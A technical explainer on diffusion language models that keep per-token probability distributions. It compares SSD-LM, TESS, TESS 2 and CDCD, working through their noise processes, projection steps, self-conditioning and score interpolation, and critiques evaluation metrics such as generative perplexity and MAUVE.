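# Diffusion language models that keep a probability distribution for each token: logit-space, simplex and score-interpolation designs

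## Text diffusion and the places where a token distribution can sit

A diffusion language model generates text by starting from noise and removing it over many passes, working on every position in a passage, or in a block of it, at the same time. Autoregressive models, which are more common, write from left to right, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, whose size V is often between 30,000 and 50,000. Before adding each token, an autoregressive model computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Many diffusion models that work on continuous vectors, as image generators do, drop this list of probabilities. Others keep it, but they differ considerably in where they keep it and how much of it carries over from one pass to the next.

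### One distribution and its uses

Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and pretend that each city name is a single token. An autoregressive model returns V real-valued scores, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_V$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.80, Sydney 0.15 and all other tokens a combined 0.05 (the numbers are invented). A user can read the 0.80 as a degree of confidence, though it may not be reliable. A temperature below one sharpens the distribution. Dividing the logits by 0.5, for example, squares each probability before renormalising, which raises the odds of Canberra over Sydney from about 5 to 1 to about 28 to 1. Nucleus (top-p) truncation keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, only Canberra and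 Sydney remain, at 0.84 and 0.16. Setting Sydney's logit to minus infinity in the original distribution bans it and raises Canberra to 0.94. These operations are arithmetic on V numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, and need no retraining.

Multiplying the next-token probabilities also gives the probability of the whole text. Diffusion models cannot compute this probability as efficiently, which makes them awkward to evaluate.

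### Gaussian diffusion, and why tokens do not fit it

Diffusion in its standard form handles data made of real numbers, such as pixel values. Han, Kumar and Tsvetkov (2022), in *SSD-LM*, summarise the recipe before adapting it to text. Training begins by mixing a clean example $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards 0 as the step number t rises to its maximum T, so late steps are almost pure noise. For a pixel of value 0.8 and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, the noisy value is 0.4 plus 0.87 times a random draw. The formula gives the noisy value at any step directly, so each training example needs only one random t. A network called the denoiser takes $x_t$ and t as input and learns to recover $x_0$, or equivalently the noise, usually with a squared-error loss.

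Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws $x_T$ from pure noise, the denoiser estimates a clean example $\hat x_0$, and the sampler corrupts that estimate again, slightly less than before:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon$$

The sampler then repeats the process. Early estimates are blurry because the input barely constrains them, and they sharpen as the noise falls. Other samplers reuse part of the old noise or follow the score. The score is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, and it points towards more likely values. The compute needed depends mainly on the number of forward passes through the network, called the number of function evaluations (NFE).

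Ordinary diffusion does not work directly on token numbers, because adding 0.3 to token number 4,017 does not give a token, and tokens 4,017 and 4,018 may be unrelated. Dieleman, Sartran and colleagues (2022), who introduced the CDCD framework in *Continuous diffusion for categorical data*, describe the problem in terms of the score, which is undefined for discrete data. They note that one can either design a corruption process for discrete symbols or place the tokens in a continuous space and run ordinary diffusion there.

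### Diffusion-LM and the vector that stands between words

Sander Dieleman's blog post *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) dates the first attempts at continuous diffusion for language to 2022 and names Diffusion-LM as the earliest. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that represents each word as an embedding, a short dense vector, and a text as a sequence of these vectors. Gaussian noise is added to the vectors, and a denoiser removes it. A final rounding step turns each vector back into a word by computing a softmax over the vocabulary and taking the most probable entry. A single loss trains the embeddings, the denoiser and the rounding step together, and words of the same part of speech end up near each other.

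Rounding was difficult because the denoised vectors, which should land on word embeddings, did not settle on any single word in practice. Li and colleagues suspected the training objective, in which the network predicted the mean of the next, slightly cleaner state, and only the terms near t = 0 required the clean vector to match a real embedding. They changed the network to predict $x_0$ itself at every noise level. They also added a "clamping trick" to the sampler, which replaces each predicted vector with the nearest word embedding before the next round of noise. They found that clamping at every step did little harm, although clamping very early seems unwise because the words are still undecided.

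A single output vector can misrepresent a distribution over tokens. Suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with Canberra at −1, Perth at 0 and Sydney at +1. If the noisy state rules out Perth and leaves Canberra and Sydney equally likely, the output that minimises squared error is their average, 0, and rounding to the nearest embedding gives Perth. Real embeddings have more dimensions (Han and colleagues used 128 when they retrained Diffusion-LM for a comparison), so such exact collisions should be rare. Still, 128 numbers cannot in general encode tens of thousands of separate probabilities, and an average vector does not reveal which mixture of words produced it.

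Diffusion-LM has a softmax in its rounding step, but it learns to match a clean vector to a word, not to give the probability of each word when the input is still noisy. So for most of the run there is no list of V numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, to sharpen, truncate or edit. Li and colleagues instead steer the model by pushing the vectors along the gradient of a classifier, and this kind of control was the main advantage their paper claimed. They also tried fixed embeddings on the probability simplex, the set of all probability distributions over the V tokens, whose corners are the single tokens. These improved the model's fit to held-out text, but learned embeddings did better on generation and control.

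### Masked and uniform diffusion

The other way out keeps the tokens discrete, and it has produced the main rivals to continuous models. Deschenaux, Galashov and colleagues (2026), in *Simplex Diffusion Models*, write the corruption as a draw from

$$\alpha_t\, e_{x_0} + (1-\alpha_t)\,\pi$$

where $e_{x_0}$ puts all its probability on the true token and $\pi$ is a fixed noise distribution. With $\alpha_t = 0.3$ a token survives at least 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise a draw from $\pi$ takes its place. In masked diffusion $\pi$ always gives a special mask symbol, so corruption hides tokens. In uniform diffusion $\pi$ gives every vocabulary entry the same chance, so corruption swaps in random tokens. In both, the denoiser outputs a full softmax at each position, and the sampler then draws discrete tokens to build the next, cleaner sequence.

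That draw discards the probabilities it was made from. If the softmax gives Canberra 0.55 and Sydney 0.45 and the draw produces Sydney, the next pass receives the same input as if Sydney had scored 0.99. Deschenaux and colleagues call this information collapse. Dieleman and colleagues similarly argued in 2022 that a discrete state can hold only a specific token or the absence of a decision, and that early commitments can cause inconsistencies that are hard to repair later.

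Discrete models nonetheless took over. *Continuous Diffusion Rivals Discrete in Language Modeling*, a post by the developers of the continuous model LangFlow, attributes a wave of discrete work after 2023 to better results and describes a recent return of interest in continuous designs. Part of the case for that return comes from RePlaid, an embedding model presented in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively*. Its developers report that RePlaid beats the uniform model Duo with fewer parameters and the masked model MDLM in the over-trained regime, but still has a compute gap of about 20 times compared with autoregressive models.

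### State, prediction, and what passes on

The state is the noisy object that the sampler carries from one step to the next, and the prediction is the denoiser's estimate of the clean token given that state. A distribution over tokens can appear in the state, in the prediction, in both, or, as in Diffusion-LM, in neither. Masked and uniform diffusion have one only in the prediction, because their state is a sequence of discrete symbols.

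CDCD also has a token distribution only in its prediction. Its state is continuous, a noisy embedding with 256 numbers per position in the main experiments, and its network outputs a softmax over 32,000 tokens. The sampler turns that softmax into a direction of movement by averaging over tokens, a step called score interpolation.

SSD-LM puts a distribution in both places. It represents each token as a vector of V logits, high at the token's own entry and low elsewhere, and adds Gaussian noise to those logits. *TESS* (Karimi Mahabadi, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) does the same for whole sequences, and *TESS 2* (2025) applies the method to a larger model. The Simplex Diffusion Models of Deschenaux and colleagues drop the logits and use Dirichlet noise, whose samples are already probability vectors.

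| Design | State | Prediction | What passes to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM | V noisy logits per position | Softmax over V tokens | One chosen token, or a small set, rewritten as clean logits with fresh noise |
| TESS | V noisy logits per position | Softmax over V tokens | The top token, rewritten as clean logits with fresh noise; the previous prediction as an extra input |
| CDCD | Noisy embedding | Softmax over V tokens | The embedding, moved in a direction that depends on all V probabilities; their average embedding as an extra input |
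| Simplex Diffusion Models | Point on the probability simplex | Softmax over V tokens | A token drawn from the prediction, mixed with Dirichlet noise and, at some sampler settings, part of the old state |

The model's current belief should be read from its prediction, even when its state also lies on the simplex. At the start of an SSD-LM run, the softmax of the state is a random point unrelated to any text, and later states still contain noise by design. A distribution-shaped state is useful because an off-the-shelf text classifier that uses the same tokens can accept it in place of words, with a small change to the classifier's input layer.

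The last column matters more than the number of places where a distribution sits. SSD-LM and TESS have distributions in both places, but a projection step then turns the predicted logits back into a state that looks like clean data. Their usual projection keeps a single token and discards the other probabilities. CDCD has a distribution in only one place, but every probability influences the next state, though only through an average vector of 256 numbers.

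In a plain diffusion model, the sampler uses each prediction to update the state and then discards it. With self-conditioning, a 2022 technique that Dieleman and colleagues credit to Chen and colleagues, the denoiser also receives its previous prediction and can refine it instead of starting afresh. For about half of the training examples, the network makes one preliminary prediction, which then serves as a constant extra input with no gradient flowing through it. For the rest, the extra input is zero, so training never requires running the whole sampling chain. In CDCD, self-conditioning added 10 to 15 per cent to training time and improved results significantly. Both CDCD and TESS feed the prediction back in a form that depends on the full softmax, so the next step can recover some of the uncertainty that a projection destroys.

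### Measuring the text that comes out

The usual score for an autoregressive model is perplexity on held-out human text, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. For a diffusion model, that probability involves a sum or an integral over every path from noise to the text, which can't be computed in practice. Papers often report an upper bound on perplexity instead. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smaller value of this bound can mean a better model, a tighter bound, or both.

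So the field mostly scores samples. Dieleman and colleagues passed generated text through an autoregressive model of 1.3 billion parameters and reported its average negative log-likelihood, AR-NLL. Generative perplexity is the exponential of the same quantity. For a text of L tokens and a scoring model R, commonly GPT-2-large,

$$\text{GenPPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log R(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

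A lower score means the text is more predictable to the scorer, which does not necessarily make it better. In Han and colleagues' tests, human continuations scored 17.75 under their chosen scorer, while text from GPT-2-xl scored 10.33. They therefore also reported the distance from the human score. Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) averages the scores of separate texts, whereas *RangeSWA* (2026) weights them by number of tokens.

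Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain the weakness with an identity. Write G for the distribution of generated texts. Then

$$L \cdot \log \text{GenPPL} = H(G) + D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)$$

The first term measures the generator's own diversity, and the second measures how far the generator is from the scorer. Reducing either one lowers the score. The best possible generator by this measure always outputs the text that the scorer rates most likely.

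As a guard, papers report unigram entropy, $-\sum_v \hat p_v \log \hat p_v$, where $\hat p_v$ is the share of token v within one generated text. Real web text scores about 5.4 in natural-log units (nats), or about 7.9 bits. This entropy measures the variety of tokens in the finished text, not how spread out the model's softmax was. A low value can reveal text that repeats a few words, and *RangeSWA* strikes out results below 5 for one of its models. But because the entropy is computed within each text, it cannot detect a model that repeats itself from one sample to the next. When Jiang and colleagues copied one fluent passage 512 times, the copies scored better than real text on both metrics, with a generative perplexity of 6.43 against 15.14 and an entropy of 5.735 against 5.443. More generally, *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026)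 proves that the best achievable trade-off between the averages of the two metrics never needs more than two distinct outputs.

MAUVE uses features from a language model to estimate the divergence between a collection of generated texts and a collection of human texts. Scores run from 0 to 100 (or 0 to 1), and higher is better. Franca and Tong built a generator that cycles through the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. It reached a generative perplexity of 19.6 with an entropy of 5.93, compared with 20.7 and 5.32 for Plaid, a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. On the 0-to-1 MAUVE scale, this generator scored 0.004 and Plaid scored 0.896.

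MAUVE is also flawed, because its rankings depend heavily on which model supplies the features. In Franca and Tong's tests, changing the encoder moved one system from second place to ninth. Sampler settings also complicate every comparison. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) points out that a pair of perplexity and entropy figures is only one of many operating points, and that the others can be reached by adjusting the softmax temperature. Lower perplexity at lower entropy may therefore reflect a lower sampling temperature rather than a better model.

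## Diffusion over logits in SSD-LM and TESS

SSD-LM and TESS use a fixed rule to map each token to a vector of V logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, so they don't have to learn a separate state space or a rounding step. A softmax can turn the noisy logits into a distribution over tokens at any diffusion step, but the shape of that distribution depends mostly on the fixed rule and the noise.

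### From a token to a noisy state

Han and colleagues represent a token w by V numbers:

$$s^w_i = \begin{cases} +K & \text{if } i = w \\ -K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

SSD-LM and TESS set K to 5, so the vector for the token Canberra has +5 in the Canberra entry and −5 in every other entry. This rule has no trainable parameters, and it puts every pair of different tokens at the same distance, so Sydney is no closer to Canberra than a comma is. Anything the model learns about similarity between words must therefore be stored in the network's weights.

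Training adds Gaussian noise with variance K² to each entry:

$$\tilde s_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, s^w + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, K^2 I)$$

With K = 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the same magnitude as the clean entries. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, Canberra's entry averages 2.5, the other entries average −2.5, and the noise around these averages has a standard deviation of 4.33. RoBERTa, the network SSD-LM uses, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, so even when Canberra's entry is at its average, about 6,200 other entries exceed it.

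Signal and noise both scale with K, so a larger K does not make the true token easier to find. K matters only once a softmax acts on the state. There it works as an inverse temperature, so a larger K puts more of the probability on the highest entries. Han and colleagues left a search over such settings to future work, and both TESS models kept K = 5.

### What the network receives and learns

SSD-LM's network is a Transformer that starts from the pretrained weights of RoBERTa-large and has about 0.4 billion parameters. It receives clean text on the left as ordinary tokens, followed by a block of noisy states. For each noisy position, the input layer applies a softmax to the state and uses the result to average the embedding table, where $e_i$ is the embedding of token i:

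$$h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{V} \text{softmax}(\tilde s_t)_i \, e_i$$

The model then adds a vector that encodes the noise level, and the Transformer layers take over.

Those layers therefore receive only the average, which has 1,024 numbers in RoBERTa-large, while the sampler works with all V numbers of the state. Many different states can produce nearly the same average. Passing a whole distribution through the input layer also does not guarantee a better model. Deschenaux and colleagues, whose states are true probability vectors, tried giving their network either this kind of average or only the embedding of the state's top token. The two inputs performed about equally well at their best settings, but results with the average depended much more on the noise settings.

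The network outputs V logits for each noisy position, and training minimises the cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the true token:

$$\mathcal L = -\log p_\theta(w \mid \tilde s_t, \text{context})$$

Han and colleagues first tried the squared-error loss that is standard in continuous diffusion, but it did not work in their pilot study. They suspect the skewed representation is the cause, and a simple calculation supports this. A prediction of −5 everywhere identifies no token, but it differs from the clean vector at only one entry, so its mean squared error is 100/50,265, or about 0.002. Cross-entropy penalises the same prediction heavily because its softmax is uniform, which gives a loss of log V, about 10.8 nats.

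The cross-entropy loss also lets us interpret the network's output as an estimate of uncertainty, because the loss is lowest when the output's softmax equals the true conditional probability of each token, given the noisy state and the context. A trained network only approximates these probabilities. Nothing trains the softmax of the noisy state to match them.

SSD-LM generates text in blocks of 25 tokens. During training, Han and colleagues cut web text into sequences of 200 tokens, picked a random position in each, and trained the network to recover the next 25 tokens from their noisy states and everything to their left. Within the block, attention runs in both directions. The loss covers only those 25 tokens, so each example provides less training signal than it would for an autoregressive model, which is trained on every position. After 100,000 steps the average loss was 3.87 nats, or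 a geometric-mean probability of about 0.02 for the true token. That average includes both nearly clean blocks and blocks of almost pure noise, and it depends on the noise schedule, so it can't be compared with an autoregressive model's loss.

### Projection and fresh noise

To generate a block, the sampler draws 25 vectors of pure noise and runs the network on them. It cannot simply treat the predicted logits as the clean state, because they can have any size and shape, while the network trained on noisy versions of vectors whose entries were all +5 or −5. A projection step therefore converts each set of predicted logits into a vector of that form. Han and colleagues tested three projections, which differ as follows for a prediction of 0.80 for Canberra, 0.15 for Sydney and 0.05 for everything else:

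- Greedy projection gives +5 to the most probable token, so it always returns Canberra.
- Sampling projection draws one token after nucleus truncation and gives it +5. At p = 0.9 it returns Canberra in 84 per cent of draws and Sydney in 16 per cent.
- Multi-hot projection gives +5 to every token in the nucleus. At p = 0.9 both Canberra and Sydney get +5, with no record of which was more likely.

Sampling worked best of the three projections. Greedy projection produced text with low perplexity but a lot of repetition. Multi-hot projection was worse than sampling overall, even though it is the only one that can keep more than one candidate token. Han and colleagues note that their training vectors always mark a single token, so multi-hot vectors never appear in training. They suggest that multi-hot projection may still work in a model trained on such vectors.

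After projection, the sampler mixes the projected vector with newly drawn noise, again with variance K² but at the next, slightly lower noise level. DDPM, the standard sampler for this type of diffusion, failed to generate sensible text in Han and colleagues' preliminary experiments. They show that its update has almost the same form as SSD-LM's, up to a factor that stays above 0.98 for 98 per cent of the steps. The difference is that DDPM reuses the noise that the network estimates in the current state, while SSD-LM draws new noise to encourage exploration.

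Because the noise is drawn fresh, the old state influences the new one only through the projected tokens, and early in a run even that influence is weak. At $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.01$, a chosen token's entry is on average 1 higher than the others, while the noise has a standard deviation of almost 5. The next prediction is therefore almost unconstrained by the previous choice, and choices become stable only as the noise falls.

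At the end of the run, the sampler picks the token with the largest entry at each position, adds the 25 tokens to the context and starts the next block. A token can change at any step while its block is in progress, but not afterwards. When a classifier steers the text, its gradient changes the predicted logits at each step.

### Whole sequences and self-conditioning in TESS

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues kept SSD-LM's ±5 vectors, noise, cross-entropy loss and fresh draw at every step. They objected mainly to its use of 25-token blocks, which prevents the model from filling in arbitrary gaps or revising the text as a whole. TESS denoises the entire output at once. To write a summary, for example, the network receives the article as clean context and 120 noisy positions for the output. Because outputs vary in length, padding tokens fill the unused positions in the training data, and the loss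 includes them. The model thus learns to end a text by predicting padding, so the user only has to set a maximum length.

Despite SSD-LM's trouble with repetition, TESS uses only greedy projection, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues call argmax. This probably worked because TESS's tasks, such as paraphrasing and summarisation, come with a source text that limits what the output can say, whereas SSD-LM continued a prompt freely. However, *TESS 2* also uses argmax, and its answers to open-ended instructions became more repetitive when the sampler ran for more than 500 steps.

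The other change is a new form of self-conditioning. In the original method, a learned layer compresses the previous prediction and the current state to the usual input size. Because both objects in TESS are logit vectors over the same vocabulary, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues could average their softmaxes instead:

$$p_{\text{avg}} = \tfrac12\left(\text{softmax}(\tilde s_t) + \text{softmax}(\hat s_0^{\,t+1})\right)$$

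Here $\hat s_0^{\,t+1}$ is the prediction from the preceding, noisier step. The result is another distribution over the vocabulary, which replaces softmax($\tilde s_t$) in the weighted average of embeddings. This needs no compression layer.

Suppose the previous prediction gave Canberra 0.55 and Sydney 0.45. The argmax projection builds the next state from Canberra alone, but Sydney still gets at least 0.225 in the averaged distribution, so the network can switch to Sydney if later context favours it. The drawback of averaging is that at high noise levels, half of the weight comes from a state that contains almost no information about the text.

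Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared both forms of self-conditioning with no self-conditioning. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure overlap with reference texts, and SARI, a metric for simplification, also compares the output with the original sentence. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Self-conditioning | Paraphrase, BLEU | Paraphrase, ROUGE-L | Simplification, BLEU | Simplification, SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
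| None | 25.9 | 59.7 | 30.8 | 44.1 |
| Original method | 28.4 | 61.7 | 43.3 | 52.2 |
| Averaged softmaxes | 29.2 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 54.2 |

Most of the gain comes from using self-conditioning in either form. The averaged version scores higher than the original on paraphrase BLEU and on SARI, but lower on paraphrase ROUGE-L and, by 2.5 points, on simplification BLEU. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues judge it the best overall. The table has no error bars, so it supports only the weaker conclusion that the averaged version, which is simpler, works about as well as the original.

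### Adapting Mistral-7B in TESS 2

Because the network's input is an average of ordinary token embeddings, logit-space diffusion can start from a pretrained language model. Han and colleagues found that SSD-LM's training loss fell faster when the model started from RoBERTa's weights. In a smaller experiment, they started both SSD-LM and Diffusion-LM from BERT. SSD-LM produced usable text, but Diffusion-LM collapsed, with a perplexity of 73,157. Han and colleagues conjecture that Diffusion-LM may be incompatible with weights from non-diffusion models.

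RoBERTa and BERT already use attention in both directions and were trained to fill in hidden words. *TESS 2* starts from Mistral-7B, an autoregressive model in which each position can attend only to earlier ones. It keeps the diffusion process of TESS, including self-conditioning, and makes three changes to ease the transition to diffusion.

TESS 2 removes Mistral's restriction on attention, so every position can attend to the whole sequence. It also shifts the labels by one position. A diffusion model normally predicts the clean token at the same position as the noisy one, but Mistral was trained to predict the next token, so TESS 2 uses the output at position i to predict the token at position i + 1. The developers consider this theoretically equivalent to the usual setup and found that it sped up training.

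The last change, UL2 masking, varies which part of the text the network must reconstruct. Each batch uses one of three schemes, chosen with equal probability. The first hides spans of 3 or 8 tokens, up to about 15 per cent of the text. The second hides spans of 3, 8 or 48 tokens, about half of the text. The third hides the end of the text and keeps the beginning, which resembles answering a prompt. A mixture of gap-filling and continuation worked best in pilot experiments.

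Adaptation took 200,000 steps on about 45 billion tokens of public text. The developers then trained the model on about 326,000 instruction-response pairs, hiding only the responses. A version that skipped adaptation scored 3.6 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, compared with 85.4 for the version trained in both stages.

The choice of Mistral came from a trial of several base models, each adapted for 35,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A separate autoregressive model then scored their text:

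| Starting point | Perplexity | Share of distinct word pairs | MAUVE (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 20.2 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Mistral | 24.3 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Mistral architecture, random weights | 54.4 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 | 880.4 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Llama 2 | 3,619.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Neither Llama model produced coherent text. Their diversity scores were nearly perfect because random words rarely repeat. Llama 3 scored as well as RoBERTa on MAUVE even though its text was incoherent. Both Llama models also did much worse than a network with random weights, so their pretraining hurt their performance over this short run.

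TESS 2 attributes Llama's slower adaptation to the switch to bidirectional attention, which changes the hidden states that the model's layers have learned to work with. One conjecture is that Mistral coped better because its original training already included some bidirectional attention. When Llama kept its one-way attention, its training curves were still worse than Mistral's, perhaps because it then lost the main benefit of diffusion. According to the paper, however, the Llama runs were far from convergence, and more training might have closed the gap. Another team had already adapted a Llama model to masked diffusion, using 65 billion tokens. The trial therefore shows only that Mistral adapts faster under this recipe.

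### Why the softmax of the state is not the model's belief

A worked example shows how little the softmax of a state reveals. The figures follow from the formulas above and the vocabulary sizes of the base models; the papers themselves do not give them. Take a perfectly clean state with K = 5, so that there is no doubt about the token. Its softmax gives the true token

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5} + (V-1)e^{-5}} = \frac{1}{1 + (V-1)e^{-10}}$$

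For RoBERTa's 50,265 tokens, the true token's probability in the clean state is about 0.30. Each wrong token gets only about 0.000014, but together they take the other 0.70. For Mistral's 32,000 tokens, the same clean state gives the true token 0.41. The difference comes from vocabulary size, not from the text or the model's certainty. Changing K has an even larger effect. With 50,265 tokens, K = 3 lowers the true token's probability to 0.008, and K = 10 raises it to 0.9999.

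Pure noise contains no information about the text, but it can produce a probability distribution just as peaked as a state that contains the answer. The largest of 50,265 independent draws with a standard deviation of 5 is typically about 21, far above the +5 that marks the true token in a clean state. Because the softmax exaggerates large values, the token with the largest draw often gets around a third of the total probability, though this share depends on K and V and varies widely from draw to draw.

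Elementary probability gives the correct way to read a state. If all tokens were equally likely in advance and there were no context, the probability of token i given the state would be

$$p(i \mid \tilde s_t) = \text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{K(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\;\tilde s_t\right)$$

This follows from the Gaussian density of the noise, in which only the state's own entry for token i distinguishes that token from the others. The factor in front is zero for pure noise, which correctly makes the distribution flat, and it grows without limit as the noise vanishes, which gives certainty. The plain softmax in SSD-LM and TESS always uses a factor of 1, which for K = 5 is right only near $\bar\alpha_t = 0.67$. It is overconfident in noisier states and underconfident in cleaner ones.

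The embedding model in *Clock Diffusion* (2026), which also generates in blocks, includes a correction of this kind in its output layer. For every token, the model computes the Gaussian log-likelihood of the current noisy state and adds it to the network's logits before taking the softmax. The noise level thus determines how much weight the evidence in the state gets, and the network supplies the information from the context. SSD-LM and TESS have no such formula. Their networks receive the noise level as an input and have to learn how much weight to give the state.

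One SSD-LM run, which Han and colleagues print step by step, shows how the network's predictions differ from the state. The prompt is about the Cassini spacecraft's last months at Saturn, and the steps count down from 2,500 to 1. At the start, the network's most probable tokens are almost all "the", a reasonable prediction when the input is pure noise, while the state's highest entries are random vocabulary items such as "frontman" and "alloy". By step 900, the network's top tokens form phrases about an ambitious mission to distant moons, but the state's top entries are still mostly nonsense.

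The state lags behind the network's predictions. A token chosen by the projection stands above the largest entry due to noise only once $\bar\alpha_t$ reaches about 0.82, near step 700 on SSD-LM's noise schedule. The printed run agrees with this estimate. The state's top entries match the network's top tokens at 12 of 25 positions at step 700, 21 at step 600 and all 25 at step 500. Only one word changes after that.

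TESS 2 measures confidence by plotting the probability that the network's output gives to the top predicted token at every position and step. In its example, the text was largely settled about 60 per cent of the way through the run, and some later parts of the sentence became certain before earlier ones.

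## Score interpolation in CDCD

CDCD's sampler averages the token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and moves the noisy state towards that average. It selects tokens only at the end of the run and, unlike SSD-LM and TESS, has no projection step.

### From token probabilities to a score

CDCD represents token i by an embedding $e_i$ and adds noise without shrinking the embedding:

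$$x = e_i + t\,\epsilon$$

In this notation, t is the standard deviation of the noise rather than a step number. In the main experiments, a sampling run starts at t = 300 and ends at t = 1. The sampler follows the differential equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -t\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

where $p_t$ is the density of noisy embeddings at noise level t. The equation adds no new noise, so the starting point determines the finished text. Its only unknown is the score, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$.

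Consider a single position first. If the true token were i, the noisy embedding would come from a Gaussian centred on $e_i$, and the score would be $(e_i - x)/t^2$, a vector that points from the state towards that token's embedding. With V tokens, there are only V such vectors. The sampler doesn't know the true token, but $p_t$ is a mixture of V Gaussians, and differentiating the logarithm of a mixture weights each component by its probability given x:

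$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p(i \mid x,t)\,\frac{e_i - x}{t^2} = \frac{\hat e - x}{t^2}, \qquad \hat e = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p(i\mid x,t)\,e_i$$

The second equality holds because the probabilities sum to one. A network that outputs a softmax over tokens therefore provides everything needed for sampling. Dieleman and colleagues call the method score interpolation because it interpolates between V known scores.

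*Efficient Perplexity Bound and Ratio Matching in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) shows that the same argument works for a whole sequence. Given the entire noisy sequence, the score at each position depends only on that position's V probabilities. For the 64-token sequences in CDCD's main experiments, the network therefore outputs 64 × 32,000 probabilities (about 2 million) and doesn't need one for every possible 64-token text, even though the tokens depend on one another.

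### One step in two dimensions

The sampler uses Euler's method, which treats the direction of movement as constant between noise level t and the next level s. Substituting the score gives

$$x_s = x_t + \Big(1-\frac{s}{t}\Big)(\hat e - x_t)$$

so each step moves the state a fraction 1 − s/t of the way to the average embedding.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens with two-dimensional embeddings: Canberra at (1, 0), Sydney at (0, 1), Perth at (−1, 0) and Darwin at (0, −1). The state is (2, 1) at t = 2, and the network predicts probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The average embedding is

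$$\hat e = 0.6\,(1,0) + 0.3\,(0,1) + 0.1\,(-1,0) = (0.5,\ 0.3)$$

The score is (−1.5, −0.7) / 4 = (−0.375, −0.175). A step to t = 1 moves the state half the distance to the average, to (1.25, 0.65).

Suppose the network had instead predicted 0.5 for Canberra, 0.4 for Sydney, 0 for Perth and 0.1 for Darwin. The average embedding is again (0.5, 0.3), so the next state is again (1.25, 0.65). The earlier prediction gave Darwin zero probability and this one gives Perth zero, but the sampler treats them identically. Self-conditioning doesn't restore the difference, because the extra input CDCD feeds back to the network is this same average embedding.

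In the real model, a distribution over 32,000 tokens has 31,999 free numbers, while the average embedding has 256. If every token has some probability, the distribution can change in at least 31,743 independent ways without changing the average. But if the embeddings are in general position, two different distributions with the same average must involve at least 258 tokens between them (in two dimensions, four are enough). The average is therefore most ambiguous early in a run, when the probability is spread over much of the vocabulary. Once only a few candidates remain, the average nearly always determines their proportions in principle, although small differences may be hard to detect.

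This loss of information does not necessarily harm the text. The network computes a new distribution from each new state, and for an exact model the noisy sequence and the noise level determine that distribution completely. Dieleman and colleagues also found little benefit from longer embeddings. AR-NLL improved from 4.493 with 16 dimensions to 4.392 with 64, then stayed almost flat up to 1,024. The loss of information matters more for control, because any edit to the probabilities, including temperature and nucleus truncation, can affect the run only by changing the average.

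### Why CDCD trains with cross-entropy

Diffusion models usually learn the score by score matching, which minimises the squared error of the score estimate. CDCD instead minimises the cross-entropy of the token prediction. *Flow Map Language Models* (2026) splits this cross-entropy into an uncertainty that no model can remove and the divergence between the predicted and true token probabilities. As in SSD-LM, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The average embedding and the score are then also correct, so a perfect model would give the same score under either objective.

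However, only cross-entropy determines the individual probabilities. Le Van Kiem, Simsekli and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, point out that it supervises the token probabilities directly, while squared error supervises only the average embedding they produce. In the two-dimensional example, both predictions have the same squared error. But if the first is the true distribution, the second has infinite cross-entropy because it gives no probability to Perth, which is correct one time in ten. CDCD's softmax estimates token probabilities because it is trained with cross-entropy, although the sampler does not need those estimates.

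The two losses also penalise errors differently, which matters because real training never reaches the optimum. The error in the score is the error in the average embedding divided by t², so squaring it gives a factor of 1/t⁴. In unweighted score matching, the same error in the average therefore counts 10,000 times as much at t = 1 as at t = 10. Cross-entropy has no such factor. At a fixed noise level, squared error is also small when a model confuses two tokens with nearby embeddings, because the average barely changes. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token, however close the embeddings are.

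### Embeddings on a sphere

CDCD learns the embeddings and the denoiser together. This would fail under score matching, because if every token had the same embedding, the network could predict the clean vector perfectly without identifying any token. *Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* (2026) similarly argues that cross-entropy and squared error have the same ideal solution, but that squared error is harder to optimise when the model is away from that solution and can make learned embeddings collapse.

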